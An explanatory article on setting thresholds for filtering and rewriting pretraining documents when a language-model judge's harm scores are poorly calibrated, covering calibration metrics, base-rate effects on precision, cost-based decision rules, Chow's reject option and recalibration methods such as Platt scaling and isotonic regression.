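# Setting filter and revise thresholds when the judging model is poorly calibrated

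## How a judge's score decides what happens to a document

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model. The developer assembles a very large corpus, mostly web pages, and trains the model to predict each next word. Models learn much of what the corpus contains, including unwanted material, so most leading AI companies filter it for safety before training. Older filters search for words on a list or run a small classifier for toxic language. A newer kind uses an existing language model to estimate how likely each document is to be harmful.

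*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024), the final project for a short course on AI alignment, describes a simple pipeline for filtering and revising training data. The developer decides what counts as undesirable (Clarke's worked example is deception), and a language model, the judge, scores each document from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be undesirable. The pipeline removes documents that score above FILTER_THRESHOLD. Documents that score between REVISE_THRESHOLD and FILTER_THRESHOLD go to a language model, which is instructed to remove the undesirable part and preserve the overall meaning. The rest go into training unchanged. Filtering is optional, so a developer can instead rewrite every document that scores above REVISE_THRESHOLD.

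Clarke describes both thresholds as adjustable, to trade safety against data diversity, but gives no rule for choosing them. Clarke also did not train any models that might have helped in finding one. Clarke proposes training two copies of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), one on the curated text and one on the original, but leaves the experiment for others to run.

The choice of threshold also affects the cost. Clarke puts the cost of judging and revising a corpus of 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at $187,500, about 4.3% of one estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train. At the prices in the post, reading the corpus once costs $37,500, and the other $150,000 covers writing the same amount of text, enough to rewrite every document. A developer who sets the revise threshold high would spend far less.

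### What each mistake costs

A threshold can let harmful text through (a false negative) or flag benign text (a false positive), which the pipeline then discards or needlessly rewrites.

Missed text matters because models can learn from very little of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recounts that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. In their own experiments, Rathi and Radford removed medical text from a corpus as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To test the effect of labelling mistakes, they flipped a share of their best classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective when the error rate was low, but further mistakes changed little once it was high. The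 flips went both ways, so the measured effect combines missed medical text with wrongly removed benign text.

False positives seemed to do little harm in one large test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help someone build a weapon, and "erred on the side of over-filtering to minimize false negatives". Their list of blocked terms caught 98% of the target documents in a mixed test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. Filtering with this list removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The resulting model's accuracy on questions about the unwanted biology fell from 39.7% to 29.9%, while its average on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. Redundancy may be part of the reason. *CleanBase* (2026), a study of the databases from which language models retrieve documents, notes that wrongly removing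 some benign documents may do negligible harm when others contain the same knowledge.

Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters lowered performance across the board. Filters also discard some kinds of benign text more often than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One filter, a common list of offensive words, removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. Clarke concedes that a model may be bad at spotting deception if it has never seen deceptive text.

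Missing a harmful document and removing a harmless one are rarely equally bad, and how much worse one is than the other depends on the type of harm. Missing one document with instructions that could help someone make a pathogen may be worse than losing a great many biology papers. For coarse language, removing harmless documents could easily be the worse error.

### Calibration and discrimination

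Clarke's score divided by 100 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, one in five of the documents that a calibrated judge scores at 0.2 is harmful. Discrimination is a separate property, which is how well the scores rank harmful documents above benign ones, regardless of their actual values.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, call the two properties "fully orthogonal". An example with ten documents shows why. Two of the ten are harmful, so the base rate, the harmful share of the corpus, is 2/10 = 0.2. The example compares three judges, using a revise threshold of 0.3 and a filter threshold of 0.7.

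| Judge | Scores of the 2 harmful documents | Scores of the 8 benign documents | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2, 0.2 | all 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0.51, 0.51 | all 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Mixed | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6 once, 0.1 seven times | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The constant judge is perfectly calibrated, since two in ten of the documents it scores at 0.2 are harmful, but it is useless here because the pipeline keeps all ten. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses the same case, a classifier that ignores its input, to argue that calibration metrics do not measure the quality of probabilities. The narrow judge separates harmful from benign documents perfectly, and a single cut at 0.5 would sort the corpus without a mistake. But its scores are far from the true probabilities, and with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 the pipeline rewrites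 every document. With the mixed judge, which is closer to what one might meet in practice, the pipeline discards one harmful document, rewrites the other harmful document and one benign one, and keeps the remaining seven.

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the judge flags. Both depend on the threshold. For the mixed judge, precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2 at the filter threshold. At the revise threshold, precision drops to 2/3 and recall rises to 2/2.

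The metrics in the table do not depend on any one threshold:

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful document outscores a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. The mixed judge gets 15 of the 16 possible pairs right, and 15/16 = 0.94.
- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for harmful, 0 for benign), so lower is better. For the mixed judge it is (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 7 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.08.
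- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts documents into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and harmful share, weighting each bin by its size. With one bin per distinct score, the mixed judge has 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.20.

None of these metrics is enough alone. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it cannot show that the narrow judge's numbers are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE can fall to zero for a judge that always states the average. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Splitting the mixed judge's scores into two bins, at 0.5, lowers its ECE from 0.20 to 0.06, although the judge is the same. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. In the table it ranks the constant judge above the narrow one, although only the narrow one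 can tell the documents apart.

For anyone setting thresholds, the two faults differ mainly in whether they can be fixed. Mapping 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 would repair the narrow judge completely, but no such map can help the constant one. More generally, *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states that an order-preserving correction based on the score alone cannot add discrimination the model lacks. In that study's comparison of classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines gave well-calibrated probabilities but ranked only 15th to 17th on AUROC.

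Developers probably won't find a published calibration figure for their judge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no figure in any of them. A judge also needs more than one figure, because the probabilities it writes out as text (verbalized probabilities) can be badly calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its output tokens are well calibrated, or vice versa.

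### Rare harm makes precision low

In a real corpus the base rate is usually far below 0.2, and this hurts precision even when the judge is good. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the share of benign documents that the judge flags. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When π, the share of documents that are harmful, is small enough, benign documents outnumber harmful ones so heavily that wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them can produce far more false positives than true positives.

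*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that makes GPT-4 Omni sort web pages into safe, toxic and "topical". Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, as an article on suicide prevention does. On 491 pages labeled by human experts, the judge had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages. Based on the counts for each category, which may overlap, roughly a third of the 491 pages were toxic. That implies a false positive rate of about 6% and an overall accuracy of nearly 90%.

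Suppose the same judge reads 100,000 pages, of which 4.1% are toxic. It catches about 3,240 of the 4,100 toxic pages and also flags about 5,750 benign ones. Precision falls from 87% to 36%. It would be 22% at a base rate of 2.1%, and under 3% for a harm found on 0.2% of pages.

These base rates are the shares that Mendu and colleagues' judge labelled toxic in Common Crawl (4.1%), in C4, a filtered corpus derived from it (2.1%), and in the rarest single categories (0.2%). The 6% false positive rate from the test pages cannot carry over to the open web, because a judge with that rate would flag at least 6% of any corpus, and this one flagged 4.1% of Common Crawl. The test pages were harder than average because most had passed an earlier screen for possible harm and many were topical. If recall stays at 0.79, a flagged share of 4.1% is consistent with a false positive rate of 1%, which would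 put precision at 77%, or of 3%, which would put it at 28%. Only human labels on a random sample of the flagged web pages could show which rate is closer.

AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not change with the base rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) showed that ROC plots can mislead when the data has few positives. Readers see that the classifier leaves 94% of benign cases unflagged and conclude that it is reliable. A precision-recall plot exposes the problem because it shows what share of the flagged cases are true positives.

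### How people choose, and how they might

Researchers who have trained models on filtered corpora have set their thresholds in different ways. Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold that gave the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which doesn't account for how harmful each type of error is. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 for the classifier that reviewed documents containing blocked terms, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2% of them. If the scores were true probabilities, the 0.0105 threshold would remove documents with only about a 1% chance of being harmful. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed a fixed share of the corpus instead of setting a probability threshold, discarding the documents that a classifier ranked as most medical until a fifth of the tokens were gone.

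Judges are often poorly calibrated, and people disagree about how bad each kind of error is, so the thresholds can't simply be calculated from the two. There are four main views on how to set them instead. The first is to correct the probabilities against labelled documents, then calculate the thresholds from an estimate of how bad each error is. The second is to trust only the judge's ranking and use labelled documents to choose thresholds that meet a target, such as a limit on the share of harmful text missed. The third, which is more expensive, is to train models on corpora filtered at several thresholds and compare the results. The fourth is to flag widely, and to rewrite or annotate flagged documents in a way that makes a false alarm hardly matter.

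## Thresholds that follow from the costs when the probabilities are right

If the judge's probabilities are correct and the developer can put a number on how bad each mistake is, they can calculate the thresholds. For each document, the developer works out the expected loss from each action and chooses the action with the lowest.

### Keep or discard

The simplest pipeline has no rewriting. Write p for the probability that a document is harmful, H for the cost of keeping a harmful document and B for the cost of losing a benign one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Keeping the document then has an expected cost of pH, and discarding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Discarding is cheaper when

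(1 − p)B < pH, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If keeping a harmful document is 20 times as bad as losing a benign one, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the developer should discard a document that is 95% likely to be harmless.

Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, allowing correct decisions to have costs too. The numerator becomes the extra cost of flagging a benign case instead of passing it. The denominator is that amount plus the extra cost of missing a harmful case instead of catching it. Elkan stresses that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate.

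Only the ratio of H to B affects the threshold, so neither has to be in dollars. The developer only has to say how many benign documents they would give up to keep out one harmful one. You can also calculate the ratio from a threshold. If the scores were true probabilities, O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 would be right for someone who thought missing a harmful document was about 94 times as bad as losing a benign one, since (1 − 0.0105)/0.0105 ≈ 94.

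### Adding a rewrite

Rewriting brings in three more numbers. Write r for the cost of a rewrite, d for the damage a rewrite does to a benign document, and ρ (rho) for the share of the harm that survives rewriting. (In the precision formula above, r stood for recall. From here on it is the cost of a rewrite.)

| Action | Cost if the document is harmful | Cost if it is benign | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
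| Keep | H | 0 | pH |
| Revise | r + ρH | r + d | r + pρH + (1 − p)d |
| Discard | 0 | B | (1 − p)B |

The cost of running the judge is missing because the developer pays it whichever action follows.

To find the revise threshold, compare revising with keeping. Revising is cheaper when

r + pρH + (1 − p)d < pH.

Moving every term with p to the right gives r + d < p[(1 − ρ)H + d], so

revise threshold = (r + d) / ((1 − ρ)H + d).

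The numerator is the developer's loss from rewriting a benign document. The denominator is mostly (1 − ρ)H, the harm that rewriting removes from a harmful document.

For the filter threshold, compare discarding with revising. Discarding is cheaper when

(1 − p)B < r + pρH + (1 − p)d.

Collecting terms gives B − r − d < p(B − d + ρH), so

filter threshold = (B − r − d) / (B − d + ρH).

The numerator is what rewriting saves when the document is benign. The denominator grows with ρH, the harm left after rewriting a harmful document.

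These formulas work only if the revise threshold is below the filter threshold. Each expected cost is a straight line when plotted against p. The line for keeping rises from 0 to H, and the line for discarding falls from B to 0. They cross at p = B/(B + H), where both cost BH/(B + H). Revising is the best choice for some documents only if its line passes below that crossing point. Substituting that value of p and dividing through by BH/(B + H) gives the condition

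ρ + d/B + r(1/B + 1/H) < 1.

If the sum is 1 or more, the developer should never rewrite, and the two-action threshold B/(B + H) applies to the whole corpus.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) and *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) derive equivalent conditions. These conditions are stricter than a check that Elkan describes, which rules out an action if some other action costs no more in every case. A poor rewrite can pass Elkan's check, because it costs less than keeping a harmful document and less than discarding a benign one, but still not be the cheapest choice at any p.

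### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that losing a benign document costs B = 1 and keeping a harmful one costs H = 20. A rewrite costs r = 0.05 and does d = 0.1 of damage to a benign document. The table shows what happens as the rewriting gets worse.

| Share of harm that survives rewriting (ρ) | Revise threshold | Filter threshold | Documents to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 94% | p from 0.7% to 94% |
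| 0.1 | 0.8% | 29% | p from 0.8% to 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 7.8% | p from 1.5% to 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 7.1% | 4.5% | none; discard above 4.8% |

For ρ = 0.1, the revise threshold is 0.15/18.1 and the filter threshold is 0.85/2.9. In the last row, the revise threshold is higher than the filter threshold. The condition above requires ρ < 0.8475, so with these costs rewriting is worth doing only if it removes more than about 15% of the harm.

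Only the quality of the rewriting changes in the table, yet the filter threshold falls from 94% to below 5%. H appears in the filter threshold only as ρH, so a rewriter that leaves 50% of the harm in place instead of 10% lowers that threshold as much as treating a missed document as 100 times as bad as a lost one instead of 20. H appears in the revise threshold only as (1 − ρ)H, so the same rise in ρ, from 0.1 to 0.5, has the effect there of lowering H from 20 to about 11. Worse rewriting therefore narrows the band by lowering the filter threshold and raising the revise threshold, whereas a higher H lowers both. How much harm the rewriter leaves in place is probably also easier to test than how bad a missed document is relative to a lost one.

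The revise threshold does not depend on B, so people who disagree about the value of ordinary web text can still agree on which documents to rewrite instead of keeping, as long as they agree on how much a rewrite damages a benign document.

You can't infer what a developer thinks about the costs from a pair of thresholds, although you can from the two-action threshold. With H = 11, r = 0.024, d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the thresholds are again about 0.8% and 29%, but this developer thinks a missed document is only about half as bad as the previous developer did. Hu analyses this redundancy in general and concludes that it makes cost terms hard to interpret when a classifier has a third option.

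### Chow's rule and three-way decisions

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may decline to classify a case, a middle action now called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the two-class form, in which every error costs 1 and every rejection costs c, with c below 0.5. The classifier rejects a case when the probability of the positive class is between c and 1 − c.

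This is the model above with H = B = 1, r = c and ρ = d = 0. The revise threshold becomes c, and the filter threshold becomes 1 − c. If correct decisions also have a cost, c is the extra cost of rejecting a case instead of getting it right, divided by the extra cost of getting it wrong instead of right (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*).

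Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Similarly, if the probabilities for a corpus are correct, adding up p over the documents the pipeline keeps gives the expected number of harmful documents among them, without labels.

Chow's band is symmetric around 0.5, and the bands in the worked example are nowhere near symmetric. Starting from Chow's rule and changing one thing at a time shows why:

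- With c = 0.05, Chow's rule rejects between 5% and 95%.
- Raising H to 20 lowers the revise threshold to r/H = 0.25% and leaves the filter threshold at 95%.
- Adding damage of d = 0.1 to benign documents triples the revise threshold to about 0.75% and barely moves the filter threshold, which is now 94%.
- Letting a tenth of the harm survive brings the filter threshold down to 29%.

The revise threshold falls towards zero because the costs are unequal, while the filter threshold falls mainly because rewriting is imperfect. A developer who copied Chow's rule and adjusted it only for the costs of the two mistakes would rewrite many documents that should be discarded.

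Yiyu Yao's three-way decisions cover this fuller case, in which one can accept, reject or defer. Yao developed them for rough set theory, which sorts objects into those that belong to a category, those that do not and a boundary region in between. In *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, which lists Yao's 2010 paper on the subject, the two thresholds represent how much wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection one will tolerate, and the costs of the three actions determine them.

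Liu and colleagues set out the derivation. They give each action a cost in each of the two possible states, which makes six costs in all, and then compare the actions in pairs. Writing K, R and D for keeping, revising and discarding, with a subscript h or b for a harmful or benign document, their thresholds become

filter threshold = (D_b − R_b) / ((D_b − R_b) + (R_h − D_h)),

revise threshold = (R_b − K_b) / ((R_b − K_b) + (K_h − R_h)).

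Substituting the six entries of the cost table into the general version gives the two formulas already derived. The general version is useful when one of the table's zeros is wrong, for instance because discarding a harmful document also loses something of value.

In their worked example, an oil company can invest in a field, decline to, or pay for further analysis. Further analysis is the best choice when the chance of oil is between 17% and 40% in one type of field, but only between 62% and 65% in another. Pausing for analysis cuts the revenue from a successful field from $10 million to $8 million in the first type and from $8 million to $4 million in the second (the other figures differ as well). As with rewriting, the range of probabilities that favors the middle action becomes very narrow when that action is a poor one.

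### How rewriting differs from asking a human

In most work on the reject option, the middle action is a way to find out the answer. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, note that rejected cases typically go to a more sophisticated procedure, such as manual classification. In a spam filter by Zhou, Yao and Luo, undecided emails wait until someone has gathered more information. A reviewer who is always right costs the same whether or not the document is harmful, so ρ and d are both zero.

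Rewriting a document doesn't reveal whether it was harmful. The document goes into training either way, and if it was harmful, some of the harm remains, so the cost of revising rises with p. A document that is 90% likely to be harmful is a good candidate for a cheap and reliable human check, but not for a rewriter that leaves a tenth of the harm behind. With the costs in the worked example, rewriting that document has an expected cost of 1.86, compared with 0.1 for discarding it.

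Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a share m of harmful documents and wrongly discards a share w of benign ones. The expected cost of asking the reviewer is then r + pmH + (1 − p)wB. This has the same form as the cost of a rewrite, with m in place of ρ and wB in place of d, so the same threshold formulas apply. Medicine has long used similar reasoning. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for a doctor who can order an imperfect test. The doctor rules out the disease below the lower threshold, starts treatment above the higher one, and orders the test in between. Both thresholds depend on the accuracy of the test, just as the thresholds here depend on the quality of rewriting.

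Human review and rewriting also differ in price. Even a perfect reviewer is worth asking only if the review costs less than BH/(B + H). This limit is always less than B, because a developer should discard a document rather than pay more than it is worth to have it reviewed. In the worked example the limit is 0.95, or 19 times the cost of a rewrite. At the prices Clarke quotes, rewriting a document of 1,000 tokens costs about $0.0003. If r = 0.05 stands for that sum, a human review has to cost less than about half a cent, which is too little to pay someone to read a page or two. People can label a sample of documents, but the middle action for a whole pretraining corpus has to be automatic.

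### What the formulas assume

The first assumption is that p is correct. Fumera and colleagues point out that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only if the probabilities are known exactly. In their example, the estimates are wrong where two classes overlap, and no value of Chow's single threshold leads to the right decisions, although a separate threshold for each class does. On images of farmland, separate thresholds also gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule for rejection rates up to 20%. That result is weak evidence, because they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy, and a rule with more thresholds will naturally do better on the data used to set them.

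A probability can also be correct for one collection of documents and wrong for another. Elkan proves a formula for converting probabilities when the base rate changes but harmful and benign documents are otherwise the same. Suppose a judge gives correct probabilities on a test set where a third of the documents are harmful, and gives one document 20%. In a corpus where 4.1% of the documents are harmful, the correct probability for the same document is about 2.1%. With ρ = 0.5 in the worked example, the pipeline should discard the document at 20% but rewrite it at 2.1%.

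The second assumption is that the developer knows the costs. Guan and colleagues observe that in practice the costs are usually unknown. They are also easy to write down inconsistently. Elkan criticises a public dataset on bank loans whose cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. The last two should be equal, because turning a customer away leaves the bank's accounts the same in either case. Elkan recommends measuring everything from one baseline, the situation before the decision.

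The pipeline's cost table is much like the bank's. Discarding a benign document costs B and discarding a harmful one costs 0, although in both cases the corpus just lacks a document. If we take the missing document as the baseline, we subtract B from every entry in the benign column. This changes the totals but not the decisions, because it lowers the cost of all three actions by the same amount.

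The table leaves out the useful text that a harmful document adds to the corpus when it is successfully rewritten instead of discarded. If that text is worth V, the filter threshold becomes (B − r − d)/(B − d + ρH − V). With ρ = 0.1 and V = 1, it rises from 29% to 45%. If V is larger than r + ρH, discarding is never the best choice, and Clarke's option of rewriting everything above the revise threshold makes sense. For this to hold in the worked example with V = 1, the rewriter would have to remove more than about 95% of the harm.

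Costs also vary from one document to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $5,000 one if it is above 2.3%. For the same reason, a single pair of thresholds can't suit both pathogen instructions and coarse language. Rewriting costs also rise with document length. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that differs from case to case, and one can do the same here by calculating r for each document. It is harder to know how ρ varies. A rewriter may easily remove one bad paragraph from a long article but fail on a text that is harmful throughout.

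The third assumption, that costs add up document by document, is probably the least realistic. If a corpus contains fifty copies of the same poison recipe, removing forty-nine of them may achieve little compared with removing the last one. Benign text can be redundant in the same way. H and B therefore depend on what else remains in the corpus, which depends on the thresholds.

This can leave the formulas with more than one answer. If missed documents follow the pattern of Rathi and Radford's labelling mistakes, where the first few did the most damage, H for each further miss is high under a strict filter and low under a lax one. The thresholds from the formulas would then keep whichever filter the developer already has. To choose between the two, the developer has to compare whole corpora, for example by training models on them, as the third view proposes.

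### Why severe harm makes small errors matter

Both thresholds get closer to zero as the harm gets more serious. In the next table, ρ = 0.1 and B, r and d are unchanged.

| Cost of keeping a harmful document (H) | Revise threshold | Filter threshold | Threshold without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 29% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.17% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.017% | 0.84% | 0.10% |

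In the last row, an error of one percentage point is enough to move a document from keep to discard. If the judge answers in whole numbers on Clarke's scale from 0 to 100, the pipeline keeps every document that scores 0 and discards every document that scores 1 or more. It never takes the middle action, because no whole number is between 0.017 and 0.84.

An error of one percentage point changes the action only for documents within a point of a threshold. When H = 1, these may be a small part of the corpus. But when harm is rare, most documents have true probabilities very close to zero, and severe harm puts the revise threshold close to zero too. A judge that assigns 1% to documents whose true probability is 0.1% is off by less than one point, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on them would look excellent. With H = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the pipeline would rewrite all of them unnecessarily.

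Wrongly keeping a document can be much worse than wrongly rewriting it. In that example, wrongly rewriting a document instead of keeping it adds at most r + d = 0.15 to the cost. Wrongly keeping one adds 18.1p − 0.15, which is 0.21 for a document with a true probability of 2% and nearly 18 for one that is certain to be harmful. But a judge that overstates low probabilities can wrongly rewrite most of the corpus. If it does so to a million documents with a true probability of 0.1%, the extra cost is about 132,000, equivalent to losing 132,000 benign documents.

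The judge's probabilities only need to be on the correct side of each threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether a probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. They prove that two ordinary classifiers, each trained for one of the thresholds, can together reproduce Chow's rule without estimating any probabilities, an approach similar to the second view.

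A developer who doubts the judge's probabilities doesn't need a separate safety margin for the doubt. Suppose the judge outputs 0.5%, and past labels suggest that the true probability for such documents is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Each action's expected cost is linear in p, so only the average of the two possibilities matters. That average is 1.05%, which is above the revise threshold of 0.83%, so the pipeline should rewrite the document even though it would have been kept at 0.5%.

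## First view: correct the probabilities, then apply the cost-based thresholds

The first view keeps the cost formulas but corrects the probabilities used with them. The developer uses a labelled sample to estimate how often documents with each score are harmful, and the pipeline substitutes that frequency for the score.

The developer uses the labels to work out what a score of 60 means, then uses the costs to decide what to do with a document that has that score. Because these steps are separate, the developer can recalculate the thresholds without new labels if they later decide that a missed document is five times as bad as they thought, or if they find a better rewriter. The corrected scores also work for any number of actions, so the developer can add human review for a few documents without starting again.

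Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that with two actions, no rule based only on the score has a lower expected cost than correcting the probabilities and then applying the cost-based thresholds. The argument also covers three actions. A rule based only on the score must treat all documents with the same score alike, and the expected cost of each action on those documents depends only on the share that is harmful.

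### Six scores, before and after correction

Suppose a judge uses only six scores and the costs are those from the worked example with ρ = 0.1 (H = 20, B = 1, r = 0.05, d = 0.1). The revise threshold is then 0.8% and the filter threshold is 29%.

| Score | Share of corpus | Truly harmful | Action on the raw score | Cost per document | Action after correction | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
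| 0 | 70% | 0.1% | keep | 0.02 | keep | 0.02 |
| 10 | 15% | 1% | revise | 0.17 | revise | 0.17 |
| 30 | 8% | 4% | discard | 0.96 | revise | 0.23 |
| 60 | 4% | 12% | discard | 0.88 | revise | 0.38 |
| 85 | 2% | 35% | discard | 0.65 | discard | 0.65 |
| 95 | 1% | 70% | discard | 0.30 | discard | 0.30 |

If the pipeline treats the raw scores as probabilities, it discards 15% of the corpus at a mean cost of about 0.167 per document. This is only a small improvement on rewriting every document without a judge, which would cost 0.196. With corrected probabilities, the pipeline discards 3%, and the mean cost falls to about 0.089. The entire reduction comes from the documents scored 30 and 60, which the pipeline now rewrites.

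If the developer raises H to 100, the thresholds fall to 0.17% and 7.8%, so the pipeline also discards the documents scored 60. If H is 1, the thresholds are 15% and 85%, and the pipeline rewrites the documents scored 85 and 95 and keeps the rest. Both cases use the same column of true rates.

For any one set of costs, the developer could get the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and moving the thresholds, here to 10 for revising and 85 for discarding. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this always works if the true rate never falls as the score rises, but they note that moving the thresholds takes as much estimation as correcting the scores. Correction is therefore more useful to a developer who expects the costs to change, or whose judge sometimes gives higher scores to safer documents.

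### Ways to fit the correction

Several standard methods turn labels into a correction. In the formulas below, s is the score divided by 100 and q is the corrected probability. The log-odds of s, ln(s/(1 − s)), are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reviews most of these methods. It assumes that the labelled documents come from the same distribution as the documents to be scored, which is a large assumption for a web corpus.

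Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single positive number T:

q = σ(log-odds(s) / T).

The developer chooses the T that makes the labels most likely. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged. The method needs few labels because it estimates only one number, and Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their image and document datasets. But it can only push probabilities towards 50% or away from it. In the six-score example, a score of 60 would stay above 50% whatever the value of T, although the true rate is 12%. Temperature scaling suits a judge that is overconfident in both directions, but this judge overstates harm at nearly every score.

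Platt scaling adds a shift:

q = σ(a × log-odds(s) + b).

The developer fits a and b by logistic regression. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a fit with a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, which turns a stated 90% into about 52%. For the six-score judge, a = 1 and b = −2.35 come within about half a percentage point of the true rate at every score from 10 to 85, but give 64% at 95, where the true rate is 70%. A score of 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so the developer has to replace it with a small number such as 1%. The choice of number can affect the fit a good deal when 70% of the corpus scores 0.

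Many descriptions, including the one in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), use the raw score in the formula instead of its log-odds. That avoids the problem at zero but may bend the curve in the wrong place. Even with unlimited labels, the raw version would give documents scored 10 a probability of about 0.6% instead of 1%, so the pipeline would keep them when it should rewrite them. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) reports a similar difference in simulations, where the raw version did quite poorly and switching to log-odds largely fixed it.

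Beta calibration has three parameters. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) gives the formula as

q = σ(a ln s + b ln(1 − s) + c),

and notes that setting b = −a brings back Platt scaling. The extra parameter lets the curve stretch low scores by a different amount from high ones. This is useful here, because a small error near 1% matters more than one near 70%. The method needs somewhat more labels than Platt scaling, has the same trouble with scores of exactly 0 or 100, and still assumes a particular family of smooth curves.

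Histogram binning assumes no curve. The developer groups the labelled documents into bins by score and sets

q = harmful documents in the bin / labelled documents in the bin.

The bins can be equally wide or hold equal numbers of documents. The weakness is that each bin needs many labels. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten items per bin, which is far too few for rare harm. If 1% of the documents in a bin are harmful, a sample of ten will include no harmful ones about 90% of the time, and the corrected probability would then be zero.

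Isotonic regression also works from counts, but never lets the corrected probability fall as the score rises. The usual procedure starts with the share of documents that are harmful at each score and pools neighbouring scores whose shares are in the wrong order. If 5 of 100 documents scored 30 are harmful but only 4 of 100 at the next score, 60, are, both scores get 9/200 = 4.5%. The pooling repeats until no pair is out of order. The result is a step function, which *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (2020) warns can have undesirable jumps. A step based on three or four documents can easily come out at 0% or 100%.

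Platt scaling tends to do better than isotonic regression when there are few labels. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) attributes this to Platt scaling relying more on the underlying model. With more labels, isotonic regression can do better. Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared five recalibration methods on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 cost-based thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Isotonic regression reduced the cost of decisions more than Platt scaling, histogram binning or two newer methods, and it was at least ten times as fast.

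The last method corrects only for a changed base rate. Elkan's formula does this when the developer knows the new base rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) showed how to estimate it from unlabelled documents. The correction multiplies the odds of each probability, s/(1 − s), by

[π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)],

where π_old is the base rate at which the probabilities were right. The procedure begins with a guess at π_new, corrects every probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

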